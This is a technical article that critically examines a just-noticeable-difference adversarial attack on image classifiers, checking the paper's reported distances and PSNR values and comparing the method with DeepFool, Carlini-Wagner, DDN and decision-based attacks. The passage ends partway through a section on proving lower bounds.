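The experiments in the 2020 paper were small. Akan and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with pictures from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, some with regularisation (the extra terms in the loss function) and some without. They scored the results with PSNR and three other measures. The universal image quality index is an early form of SSIM without the two constants. The spatial correlation coefficient compares fine detail such as edges, and visual information fidelity estimates how much of the original's information survives in the copy. An identical copy scores 1 on these three measures.

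| Measure | ImageNet, with | ImageNet, without | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 370 | 350 | 341.14 | 341.21 |
| Universal image quality index | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Spatial correlation coefficient | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Visual information fidelity | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Regularisation improved every score on ImageNet, most of all the match in fine detail. It made little difference on CIFAR-10, which the researchers attribute to the low resolution of 32 by 32 pixels. The captions give ten images per dataset, but the text gives eight for CIFAR-10, half of them with regularisation, so each CIFAR-10 column may average only four images.

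The CIFAR-10 scores also contradict each other. A visual information fidelity of 0.12 means the altered image keeps little of the original's visual information, while a PSNR of 341 would mean the two images are practically identical.

The 2020 paper tests no other attack, so no measurements support its claim that the images look more natural than those of the best existing methods. The researchers tested object detection on a single photograph of a road. RetinaNet detected a nonexistent car with 91% confidence when they used regularisation and 89% when they did not.

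### The comparison with other attacks

The later paper is much more ambitious. Akan and colleagues attacked VGG16 (an older 16-layer network) on CIFAR-10, Inception v3 on ImageNet, and RetinaNet on COCO. Each table of classification results covers 300 or 500 images.

The experiments compared the JND method with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the fast gradient value method (FGV) and DeepFool. FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount. It was originally a single step, but here it was repeated. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeatedly moves the image to where the nearest decision boundary would be if the boundaries were flat.

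DeepFool is the most demanding of the three comparisons because it is designed to minimize L2 distance. Akan and colleagues report the L2 distances in the table below. The other two columns are calculated from them, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1. The ranges for ImageNet cover the two usual input sizes, 224 by 224 and 299 by 299 pixels.

| Dataset and attack | L2 distance | Root-mean-square change per value, in grey levels | PSNR this implies, in decibels |
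|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, JND | 0.21 | 0.97 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 0.54 | 2.5 | 40 |
| ImageNet, JND | 0.1185 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 70 to 73 |
| ImageNet, DeepFool | 0.1178 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 70 to 73 |

On ImageNet, DeepFool's images were 0.6% closer to the originals than the JND images in L2 and slightly closer in L1. The abstract's claim that JND images are "less perturbed" than those of all three rivals is therefore wrong for ImageNet by these two norms. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply DeepFool's final perturbation by 1.02 to make sure that it crosses the boundary, and DeepFool's lead would probably be larger without this margin. If Akan and colleagues kept that setting, DeepFool reached the boundary at about 0.1155.

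On CIFAR-10, the JND method's distance from the original image was 2.6 times smaller than DeepFool's. This result is hard to believe, because FGSM and FGV also ended much closer to the original than DeepFool did, at 0.393 and 0.236 in the 25%-confidence test on the same dataset. Of those three methods, only DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary, so its distance should not be much larger than theirs.

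Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the opposite order on two CIFAR-10 networks, where DeepFool's perturbations were four to five times smaller than FGSM's and slightly smaller than those of a much slower optimisation method. They used FGSM as a single step, which puts it at a disadvantage, and they do not guarantee that DeepFool finds the true minimum. Still, DeepFool's average in the JND experiments was more than twice that of simple gradient ascent, which suggests a mistake in the DeepFool run, such as a different pixel scale. The result is even stranger if the JND attacks were targeted, since a targeted attack has to reach one particular label while DeepFool can take the nearest.

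The abstract also says that JND images are "more successful" at fooling the models. Success rate is not very informative for attacks like the JND method and DeepFool, which keep changing the image until the label is wrong. With enough steps, either should succeed on nearly every image.

### Speed

The JND method needed an average of 91 steps to reach 25% confidence on CIFAR-10, compared with 126 for FGSM and 269 for FGV. Part of its advantage over FGV comes from the settings. Both methods move pixels in proportion to the gradient of the loss, but the JND method multiplies that gradient by 0.5 (its learning rate times the weight on the loss) and FGV by 0.4.

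The choice of label probably matters more. FGV climbs the loss for the true label, and that loss is almost flat when the classifier is confident. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that a correct label often starts with a score very close to 1, and the loss then grows by several orders of magnitude during the attack, so no single learning rate suits every step. Descending the loss for a wrong label avoids the slow start. For the three-pixel classifier, this made the first step 2.7 times as long, and would have made it 99 times as long if the score for "cat" had been 0.99 instead of 0.73. If the JND attacks were targeted, as the later paper's plots suggest, much of the gap between 91 and 269 steps may come from this difference rather than from the JND idea.

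FGSM does not have this problem, because it ignores the size of the gradient, but its reported CIFAR-10 results are hard to reconcile with its step size of 0.5. If that means half a grey level, one step gives an L2 distance of 0.109, and four steps in the same direction give 0.43, already more than the 0.393 reported after 126 steps. If it means 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, one step would change every value by half the brightness range. Either the steps almost completely cancelled out, or the researchers used a different step size from the one they reported.

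Running time is a fairer basis than step count for comparing the JND method with DeepFool, because each DeepFool step needs a gradient for every class it considers. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed DeepFool at 800 milliseconds per image on GoogLeNet, the predecessor of Inception v3, and FGSM at 80 milliseconds. A JND step takes about as much computation as a single step of FGSM. At that rate, the 63 steps the dog photograph needed would take about five seconds, roughly six times as long as DeepFool.

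### PSNR values far outside the usual range

The PSNR scores in the later paper run from 338 to 392, which cannot be decibels in the usual sense. According to the formula in the documentation of deepinv, a software library for imaging, PSNR depends only on the L2 distance, the number of values and the largest possible pixel value. With values between 0 and 1, an L2 distance of 0.1185 gives 70.3 decibels for a three-colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and 72.8 for one of 299 by 299.

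The PSNR between two different 8-bit images is highest when they differ by one grey level in one colour channel of one pixel. That gives about 100 decibels for a 224-by-224 colour image and 83 for a CIFAR-10 image. A PSNR of 338 decibels would require a root-mean-square change of about one part in 80 quadrillion of the brightness range. That is smaller than ordinary 64-bit arithmetic can resolve for numbers near 1, where its precision is about one part in 9 quadrillion.

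The most likely source of error is the maximum pixel value. According to its documentation, skimage's *peak_signal_noise_ratio*, a widely used function for computing PSNR, estimates the image's range from its data type by default. If an image with values up to 255 is stored as 64-bit integers, the function may use a maximum of about 9 quintillion, which would add 331 decibels to the score. In that case, a reported PSNR of 392 decibels should have been about 61, which is a plausible value.

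This is a guess, since Akan and colleagues give no explanation, and it does not fit all the scores. The same correction turns a score of 338 into 7 decibels, which would mean a badly damaged picture, while even DeepFool's L2 distance on CIFAR-10 implies 40 decibels. In the 2020 paper, the correction gives a plausible 39 decibels for ImageNet images with regularisation and 19 for those without, but only 10 for CIFAR-10.

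If the error added a constant to every score, the differences between scores would still be valid. In that case, the 20-decibel gap between the ImageNet images with and without regularisation in 2020 means that regularisation made the perturbation ten times smaller.

### Distances that do not fit together

The three norms limit one another, so one can check the reported distances without access to the images. The root-mean-square change in an image can never exceed the largest change. For an image with d values, this means

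L2 ≤ √d · L-infinity

The JND images from ImageNet have a reported L-infinity distance of 0.0002, which could be as high as 0.00025 before rounding. The L2 distance can be at most √d times the L-infinity distance, where d is the number of values in the image. At 224 by 224 pixels, √d is 388, so the L2 distance could be at most 0.097, which is below the reported 0.1185. At 299 by 299, the standard input size of Inception v3 according to Rony and colleagues, the limit rises to 0.129. The two reported distances can then both be correct, but only if nearly every value in the image changes by almost the maximum.

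The FGSM results also suggest the larger size. FGSM's L1 distance on ImageNet is 400 times its L2 distance, but L1 can never be more than √d times L2, so the images must have been larger than 224 by 224.

The larger size still does not rescue the JND results, because there is a second limit that holds for images of any size:

L2² ≤ L1 · L-infinity

The sum of the squared changes cannot exceed the sum of the absolute changes times the largest absolute change, because squaring a change multiplies it by itself, and no change is larger than the largest one. For the perturbation (3, 0, −4), the left side is 25 and the right side is 7 · 4, or 28. For the JND images from ImageNet, the left side is 0.0140 and the right side is only about 0.01. Rounding is too small to explain the difference. Averaging cannot explain it either, because both limits also hold for averages over many images.

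The two DeepFool distances reported for CIFAR-10 are inconsistent. Each image has 3,072 values, so the reported L-infinity distance allows an L2 distance of at most 0.47, but the paper gives 0.54. This is another reason to doubt the large advantage reported on that dataset.

The paper's formula for the L2 distance also lacks the square root. If the researchers computed it as printed, 0.1185 is the squared distance and the distance itself is about 0.34. The root-mean-square change in a typical 299-by-299-pixel image would then be about 0.17 grey levels, roughly three times the largest change they report. The missing root may be only a misprint, but restoring it does not make the three norms agree. At least one column must come from a different scale, a different set of images or a faulty calculation.

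### Changes too small to save

If the L-infinity distance of 0.0002 is correct, no pixel value moved by more than about a twentieth of a grey level (0.0002 × 255 ≈ 0.05). An ordinary 8-bit image file can only hold whole grey levels, so if the attack raised a value from 100 to 100.05, saving the picture rounds it back to 100. The saved file is then identical to the original, and the classifier would label it correctly again.

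Such an adversarial image exists only as a list of fractional numbers in the computer's memory. That is enough for studying how the network responds to its inputs, but nobody could post the picture online or send it to a classifier as a normal file. (Software that cuts off the fraction instead of rounding it would turn 99.95 into 99. The change would survive, but it would be twenty times as large as intended.)

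An 8-bit image can be just as close to the original in L2. At a distance of 0.1185, about 900 of its more than 150,000 values could differ by one grey level each. Carlini and Wagner also fooled Inception v3 with changes of this kind, to the lowest-order bits. Rony and colleagues suggest rounding the image to whole levels at every iteration of an attack, so the result is always a valid image.

The JND method could not simply adopt this suggestion and round after each step. If 63 steps together move a pixel by a twentieth of a level, each rounding would return the image to its starting point. It would be better to keep the fractional image for computing the next step and test the label on a rounded copy. The copy would remain identical to the original until some value had moved by half a level, about ten times the reported maximum, so K would be larger.

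Rounding is less of a problem for CIFAR-10. An L2 distance of 0.21, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about one grey level, and most of a change that size would remain after rounding.

### Was the comparison fair?

FGSM, FGV and DeepFool were not state-of-the-art in 2021, although the abstract describes them that way. Carlini and Wagner had published a stronger attack in 2016, and in 2018 Rony and colleagues described it as the most effective white-box attack for small L2 distances. Rony and colleagues' own attack, DDN, reached similar distances with as few as 100 iterations. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, DDN did better than Carlini and Wagner's method and took less than ten minutes for 1,000 images, while theirs took more than 35 hours. Rony and colleagues used a pre-trained Inception v3, the same network as in the JND experiments, and published their code. A comparison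 with DDN would have been a much better test of whether the JND method finds small perturbations.

The tuning also favoured the JND method. Akan and colleagues chose its settings by the rule that rewards PSNR, SSIM and a low number of steps, and then used PSNR, L2 distance and speed as evidence of its quality. They tuned it on held-out images, which was good practice, but the method still had an advantage on the measures it was tuned for. It also had several settings to tune, while FGSM and FGV had one each and DeepFool had none. They could at least have reported results for several settings of each attack, so that readers could compare distances at the same number of steps.

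If the tuning used the same inflated PSNR values as the results, image quality had almost no effect on the rule's score. Making a perturbation ten times smaller adds 20 decibels to the PSNR. That raises the score by 40% if the PSNR starts at 50, but by only 5% if it starts at 370, which is about the gain from cutting the number of steps by 5%. The chosen settings may therefore be far from the best ones for distance, and the ImageNet result may understate how well the method can do on that measure.

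The phantom car shows that the JND cost function can be adapted to an object detector. Targeted forms of FGSM and FGV could have been tried on the same task, so the example is not evidence of an advantage over them.

Finally, neither paper tested the images on people, although the 2020 paper says that they can "cheat humans" and both papers treat natural appearance as a main advantage of the method. If the distances are right, a viewing test against DeepFool would be pointless for the first flips on ImageNet, because an ordinary 8-bit screen cannot show a twentieth of a grey level and would display both attacks' images as the same picture as the original. A test would be more useful for CIFAR-10, for the phantom cars, and for the images at the end of a series, which the network mislabels with about 99% confidence and which the 2020 paper shows alongside the first flips.

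### What survives

The most secure result is that small steps along the gradient reliably make undefended networks give wrong labels. Akan and colleagues found this with two classifiers and a detector, consistent with earlier results from FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. The near tie with DeepFool in L2 on ImageNet is also plausible, because a gradual series of changes that stops at the first wrong label should end close to the decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 result needs a new DeepFool run before anyone relies on it, and the PSNR and L-infinity figures are not usable as printed.

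No independent group appears to have published a replication. Replicating the experiments would take little computing power, but it would require the original code or clarification of the pixel scale, the image size, the target labels and the software used to calculate PSNR.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also use a visual threshold for machines. They predict the "just recognizable difference", which they define as the smallest visual difference that machine vision can detect, to compress video for machines at a lower bit rate while maintaining the machines' accuracy. They therefore try to keep the changes from compression below this threshold, whereas an attacker tries to exceed it.

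## How it differs from attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

The JND method follows one series of images and stops at the first wrong label. DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, which means it searches for the smallest perturbation in any direction that changes the label. The two methods solve different problems, although Akan and colleagues report both sets of perturbations in the same tables. Many robustness tests instead use fixed-budget attacks, which look for a wrong label within a size limit the tester sets in advance.

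### The three problems side by side

Let M be the classifier, x the image, y its true label and δ the perturbation.

| | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First flip | Follow the series x(0), x(1), x(2), … and find the smallest k for which M[x(k)] ≠ y | The image x(K) and the step count K |
| Minimum norm | Minimise ‖δ‖ subject to M(x + δ) ≠ y | The smallest label-changing perturbation, whose norm is the flip distance |
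| Fixed budget | Maximise Loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε | The perturbation within the limit ε that raises the loss most, whether or not the label changes |

In the minimum-norm and fixed-budget problems, the pixel values of x + δ must also stay in the valid range.

No norm appears in the first-flip problem, so the size of x(K) − x(0) depends on the rule that produced the series.

A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image, so testing many images gives one point on the robustness-perturbation curve. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, and those distances can be used to calculate accuracy at any perturbation limit without rerunning the attack. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, prefer minimum-norm attacks for this reason. One could also draw a curve from the perturbations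 that first change each image's label, but if they were larger than necessary, the model would look more robust than it is.

The fixed-budget problem is easier to solve than the minimum-norm problem. Rony and colleagues explain that the fixed-budget limit applies only to δ, so an attacker can shorten a perturbation that has grown too long. The minimum-norm problem requires a wrong label, and no simple formula finds the nearest point where the label is wrong. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe both problems as ways to balance a confident wrong label against a small perturbation.

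### A classifier with two inputs

A linear classifier with only two inputs, a and b, shows what each problem returns. Its score is

s = 3a + 4b − 5

and the label is right while s is positive. At the point (2, 1), the score is 5. The gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so a move of length 1 straight down the gradient lowers the score by 5. No other direction lowers it faster, and the flip distance is therefore 1. (At exactly that distance the score is zero, a tie, so a wrong label needs a tiny bit more.)

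Each step of length 0.3 down the gradient lowers the score by 1.5. The score is 0.5 after three steps and −1 after four, so K is 4 and the perturbation has length 1.2. With steps of 0.03, K is 34 and the length is 1.02. Both sets of steps go in the best possible direction and differ only in how far they overshoot.

A fixed-budget attack with a limit of 0.9 lowers the score only to 0.5 and fails. With a limit of 2, it moves the full distance and ends at (0.8, −0.6) with a score of −5. That perturbation is twice as long as necessary because the attack doesn't minimize length within the limit.

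The smallest perturbation also depends on the norm. If both inputs fall by the same amount, the score drops by 7 per unit, so each must fall by 5/7. This is the smallest L-infinity change, although its L2 length is slightly more than 1. The smallest L1 change alters only b, which has the larger effect per unit.

| Perturbation | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −0.8), smallest in L2 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
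| (−5/7, −5/7), smallest in L-infinity | 1.43 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| (0, −1.25), smallest in L1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| (−0.72, −0.96), first flip with steps of 0.3 | 1.68 | 1.20 | 0.96 |

### Overshoot and direction

Overshoot is easy to remove. In the series with steps of 0.3, the boundary lies somewhere between lengths 0.9 and 1.2. Testing the midpoint and keeping the half that contains the label change halves the interval. Ten such tests, which use only the classifier's label, narrow it to 0.0003. Reaching the same accuracy with tiny steps would take more than 3,000 gradient computations.

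Bisection shortens a perturbation without changing its direction, so it may not find the smallest one. Suppose a series changes only a, again in steps of 0.3. The label flips at the sixth step, at length 1.8, and bisecting back towards the original shortens the perturbation to 5/3, or about 1.67. The resulting point is on the boundary, but two thirds further from the original than the nearest boundary point.

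*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gives a condition that can reveal such errors for L2. A boundary point can be the nearest one to the original image only if the perturbation is parallel to the gradient at that point. For a linear classifier, the perturbation length needed to reach the boundary is the flip distance divided by the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. Changing only *a* gives a cosine of 0.6, so the perturbation must be 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times the flip distance.

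In high dimensions, a poor direction requires a much larger perturbation. The cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a linear classifier of 224-by-224 colour photographs, a perturbation in a random direction would have to be roughly 388 times the flip distance to reach the boundary, and half of all directions would never reach it.

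Even the gradient can give a poor search direction. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, ran the fast gradient sign method as a search along a single line for the shortest perturbation that gave a wrong label. This removes the overshoot, but on Inception v3 the median perturbation was still 4.3 times as long in L2 as DeepFool's.

In the JND method, the loss gradient changes direction as the image changes, and x(K) − x(0) combines steps from the whole path. The procedure does not check whether this total perturbation is parallel to the gradient at x(K). Bisecting the last step would improve the method with little extra computation, but it would not check this either.

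### DeepFool: repeated linear approximation

For a linear score, a formula gives the nearest boundary point directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write the perturbation as

r = −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

where f(x) is the score and w its gradient. In the example, r is −5/25 · (3, 4), or (−0.6, −0.8), which is the smallest L2 perturbation in the table.

A network's score is not linear, so DeepFool treats it as linear around the current image and recalculates after each move. Suppose the example's score changes from s to s + s²/10. The nearest boundary stays where it was, so the flip distance is still 1, but the score at (2, 1) is now 7.5 and its gradient has length 10. DeepFool's first step is therefore 0.75 long and stops short of the boundary. The second step adds 0.225 and the third 0.025, for a total of 0.9997. DeepFool's usual extra 2% then takes the image across the boundary, at a length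 of 1.02.

With more than two classes, DeepFool makes this estimate for each wrong label and moves towards the nearest boundary, which may not be that of the class with the second-highest score. Suppose one class trails the current label by 2 and the gradient of the score difference has length 1. The estimated distance to its boundary is 2. For another class that trails by 5 but has a gradient of length 5, the estimated distance is 1.

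Like the JND method, DeepFool stops at the first wrong label and doesn't then look for a point nearer the original image, so the two methods are more alike than their problem statements suggest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the two-class version of DeepFool as gradient descent with an automatically chosen step size. The JND method uses a fixed learning rate and does not estimate the distance to the boundary.

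Akan and colleagues leave out the number of steps when they object that DeepFool needs nearly 1,000 times as many gradient calculations as their method on ImageNet because it checks 999 wrong labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needs fewer than three steps. Three steps with 1,000 gradients each would take 3,000 calculations, about 48 times the 63 that the JND method needed for its dog photograph. DeepFool also doesn't have to check every class. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes as a DeepFool setting. Rony and colleagues counted an average of 41 gradient computations when they ran DeepFool on Inception v3.

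### Carlini and Wagner: searching for the right weight

The attack that Szegedy and colleagues published in 2013 put both aims into one sum, a loss for the chosen wrong label plus a constant times the squared distance. They then searched for the constant that gave the smallest successful perturbation. Carlini and Wagner refined this approach in 2016. Their L2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

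where f is the amount by which the highest other raw score exceeds the target's, or zero if the target is ahead. Once the target label wins, f is flat, and only the distance term is left to act on the image.

In the two-input example, f equals s while s is positive and is zero otherwise. At distance d straight down the gradient, the sum is d² + 5c(1 − d) up to the boundary and d² beyond it. The minimum is at d = 2.5c if c is below 0.4, and at the boundary for any larger c. With c at 0.2, the minimum is halfway to the boundary, so the image keeps its label. A binary search over c between 0 and 1 would find that 0.5 changes the label, 0.25 and 0.375 don't, and 0.4375 does, and would then close in on 0.4.

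In the example, any c above 0.4 would work. In a network, a large c makes the first steps depend almost entirely on the loss, so the image may cross the boundary far from the nearest point. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the larger values gave longer perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. In their tests of different loss functions, they used 20 rounds of binary search, each with 10,000 steps of gradient descent. They also start from several random points near the original, because a single descent can get stuck.

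The JND cost function has the same two terms, and the ratio λ₁/λ₂ corresponds to c. Akan and colleagues fixed this ratio at 10 for every image in both classification experiments. But when Rony and colleagues recorded the best c for each MNIST digit, the values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of 65,536.

The choice of loss also affects the size of the perturbation. Cross-entropy, which Akan and colleagues suggest for classifiers, keeps falling after the label has changed. If f in the example also kept falling, setting c to 0.8 would take the image to d = 2, twice the flip distance. On MNIST with randomly chosen target labels, Carlini and Wagner found that cross-entropy produced perturbations about a quarter larger than those from the difference in raw scores.

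The JND method cannot drift far past the boundary, because it stops at the first flip, but the point where it stops need not be the nearest one. At a minimum of the weighted sum, the gradients of the distance term and the loss cancel, so the perturbation is parallel to the loss gradient. With two classes, this is the condition that Chen and colleagues give for a nearest point. A series that stops before reaching that minimum need not satisfy the condition.

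### DDN and FMN: shrink after success, enlarge after failure

Searching for c means running the whole attack many times. Rony and colleagues designed DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, to control the length of the perturbation directly. Each iteration has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and scale it to a set length.
2. Add it to the perturbation.
3. If the current image already has a wrong label, reduce the target length by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
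4. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to exactly the target length.

DDN returns the smallest perturbation it found that gave a wrong label. Because it scales the gradient, a nearly flat loss doesn't slow the attack down.

In the two-input example, the target length starts at 1. It rises to 1.05, where the label is wrong, falls to 0.9975, where the label is right, and rises to 1.0474, where the label is wrong again. A cut and a rise together multiply the length by 0.9975, so the successful lengths slowly decrease towards the boundary. At the 39th iteration, DDN's perturbation has length 1.0012. The JND stopping rule would have ended the run at the first iteration, with a perturbation of length 1.05.

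DDN can also correct a wrong direction. If the poor perturbation that changes only a, (−5/3, 0), lies just beyond the boundary, a gradient step of length 0.5 turns it into (−1.97, −0.4). DDN then shrinks it to 95% of its length before the step. The result points more nearly down the gradient, and the label is still wrong, with a score of −0.92. In the new direction the boundary is only 1.34 away, down from 1.67. Further iterations keep turning the perturbation, so the image moves along the boundary towards the point nearest the original image.

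DDN works only for L2. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. FMN shortens a perturbation that exceeds the target length but doesn't stretch a shorter one, because always stretching to the full length hampers the search in norms other than L2. It also uses the difference in raw scores as its loss instead of cross-entropy.

Until FMN finds its first wrong label, it estimates the limit with the same linear approximation as DeepFool:

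ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L / ‖∇L‖_q

Here L is the raw-score difference and q is the norm that pairs with p. L2 pairs with itself, and L1 pairs with L-infinity. For the two-input example, the formula gives 5/5 for L2, 5/7 for L-infinity and 5/4 for L1, which are the three exact flip distances. After the first success, FMN shrinks and enlarges the limit by a percentage that decreases during the run, so the swings across the boundary get smaller. It can also start from an image of another class, first using ten rounds of bisection to get close to the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024) adds a search for better attack settings and begins with an infinite limit, so the limit doesn't restrict the first steps.

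### Finding the boundary from labels alone

All of these methods need gradients. A decision-based attack uses only the model's labels, which don't show which direction to move in when the image is away from the boundary. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack solves this by starting with a misclassified image and moving towards the original. In an untargeted attack, the starting image is made of random pixels. At each step, the attack tries a random move that keeps the distance from the original the same, followed by a small move towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong.

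Suppose the attack on the two-input classifier starts at (2, −3), where the score is −11. It moves straight back towards (2, 1) and reaches the boundary at a distance of 1.25, where the perturbation is (0, −1.25). Moving sideways to a perturbation of (−0.35, −1.2) keeps that length and gives a score of −0.85, so the attack can then shorten the perturbation to 1.07. Moving the opposite way, to (0.35, −1.2), restores the correct label, so the attack rejects that move.

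About half of all sideways moves should succeed close to a flat boundary. Brendel and colleagues use this to set the step size. If far fewer than half succeed, the boundary curves too much over that distance, and the attack takes shorter steps. On Inception v3, the median perturbation was only 12% longer than DeepFool's, although the attack uses no gradients.

The Boundary Attack needs many queries. Chen and colleagues point out that online services limit queries (Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time) and may treat many similar images as fraud. The Boundary Attack discards its failed moves, but HopSkipJumpAttack uses them too. From a point on the boundary, it tests many tiny random changes and averages them, counting a change positively if the label is wrong and negatively if it is right. The average points approximately along the gradient, so the attack takes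 a step in that direction and then bisects back to the boundary. Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, two classes and a smooth enough score, this process converges to a point that satisfies their parallel condition.

*ADBA* (2024) saves more queries by testing two directions at one well-chosen distance to see which is better, instead of locating the boundary exactly for each. In the example, moving a distance of 1.1 down the gradient makes the label wrong, but changing only b by 1.1 leaves it right, so the gradient direction is better. In tests on six ImageNet models, the method outperformed four leading decision-based attacks.

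### The leading methods in 2025 and 2026

DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are now mainly of historical interest. Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks, and DDN ranked first for L2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all normalised or projected the gradient so that its raw size did not determine the step. The JND method uses a fixed step size and does not normalise or project the gradient, so the size of each step depends on the gradient's raw size.

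By 2026, the strongest tests combined several attacks and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) selected such combinations from a pool of seven minimum-norm methods. Their combinations rely mainly on σ-zero for L0 and on APGDmin for L1. For L2 they use PDGD, ALMA and APGDmin, and for L-infinity they use APGDmin, PDPGD and FMN. DDN was in the pool, but the selection procedure did not choose it for L2.

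These newer methods build on the older ones. APGDmin adapts automatic projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack, by shrinking the perturbation limit after a success and enlarging it after a failure, as FMN does. PDGD and ALMA, like Carlini and Wagner's attack, use a weight to balance keeping the perturbation small against changing the label, but they adjust the weight during the run instead of restarting for each value.

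### A different measure, or a less exact search?

The JND method is simple and takes little computation. It computes one gradient per step, has no inner search, and needed only dozens of steps on the two ImageNet photographs with plotted results. In Rony and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's attack used an average of 21,309 gradients per image, and DDN used at least 100. DeepFool used only 41, which weakens the case for the JND method on computation, but the JND method is easier to program and can target a chosen label, which DeepFool in its usual form cannot.

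Besides keeping the norm small, Akan and colleagues penalise unnatural images in their cost function. They note that DeepFool does nothing to keep an image natural. A slightly larger but smoother perturbation could be less visible. If their method minimised a combination of distance and roughness, a smaller L2 distance from DeepFool would not show that the method was inexact.

Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, show what a real change of measure looks like. They developed their attack for IceCube, a neutrino detector at the South Pole, where a perturbation matters only if the instruments could plausibly have recorded the altered data. Their distance is the average of

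((original value − changed value) / uncertainty)²

over all the values. A large change to an uncertain measurement can therefore count for less than a small change to a precise one. The attack minimises this distance plus a term for the classifier's score, and if every way of changing the label is too implausible, it leaves the label as it was.

With this distance, the nearest boundary point can move. Suppose that in the two-input example a has an uncertainty of 2 and b an uncertainty of 1. The closest boundary point is then at a perturbation of (−1.15, −0.38), which has an ordinary L2 length of 1.22. The first flip with steps of 0.3 has almost the same length, 1.2, but only because the steps were too long, and shorter steps would reduce it. They would not change the 1.22, which comes from the exact solution to a different problem.

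By this test, the JND method is mostly a less exact search. Its result changes with the learning rate, and it stops as soon as the label changes. A wrongly labelled image with a lower penalised cost may exist a little further along the boundary, but the method does not search for it. The smoothness and range penalties, as printed, are too weak to move the minimum much, so the cost is essentially squared L2 distance, which DeepFool and DDN also try to keep small.

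The first flip would be an exact measure if the experimenter fixed the path in advance, for example by gradually blurring a photograph, because there would be no better direction to find and bisection could remove the overshoot. But in the JND method, the path depends on the photograph, the model's gradients, the weights and the target label.

To make naturalness part of the measure, one could minimise

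‖δ‖² + μ · TV(x + δ) subject to M(x + δ) ≠ y

with one published value of μ, the weight on total variation, for all images and models. The search would have to continue after the first flip, as DDN's does. Any attack could then compete on the same quantity, and a lower value would mean a better search.

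## How close a found perturbation is to the true minimum

Even the better of two searches may stop well above the true minimum. If an image at distance 0.5 gets a wrong label, the flip distance is at most 0.5. It could be smaller, because an attack tests only a tiny fraction of the nearer images, and any of the others might also get a wrong label. Every distance found by an attack, including the JND method, DeepFool and DDN, is therefore an upper bound on the flip distance. A lower bound is a claim about all the images within some radius, so establishing one requires a proof rather than more searching.

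### A lower bound on a very small network

Most image classifiers alternate weighted sums with simple nonlinear units. The commonest is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Take an invented network with one input, x, and two such units. Its label is right while the score

s = 4 − ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(−x)

is positive. The original image is x = 0.5. An attack that follows the gradient increases x, because that lowers the score, and it reaches the boundary at x = 4, a distance of 3.5. The boundary on the other side, at x = −2, is only 2.5 away. The attack never finds it, because a small move in that direction raises the score.

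The simplest kind of proof, interval arithmetic, tracks the smallest and largest value that each unit could take. If x can move by up to 1.5 either way, it lies between −1 and 2. Then ReLU(x) is at most 2 and ReLU(−x) at most 1, so the score cannot fall below 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, and the flip distance is at least 1.5. This bound is too cautious because it allows for both units reaching their maximum together, although x cannot be positive and negative at once.

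We can find the exact flip distance by treating positive and negative x separately. The score is 4 − x for positive x and 4 + 2x for negative x. Both expressions are linear, and setting each to zero gives the boundary points 4 and −2. The flip distance is exactly 2.5.

### Why the exact problem is hard

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of units that are on and off, and each combination is a separate linear problem. With 100 units, that can be more than 10³⁰ problems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, so a shortcut that works for every network is unlikely. One can check a proposed input quickly by running the network on it, but nobody has found a fast method that solves every case. Such a method would also solve thousands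 of other problems that people have long failed to solve efficiently.

The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate the clause:

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + (1 − C)))

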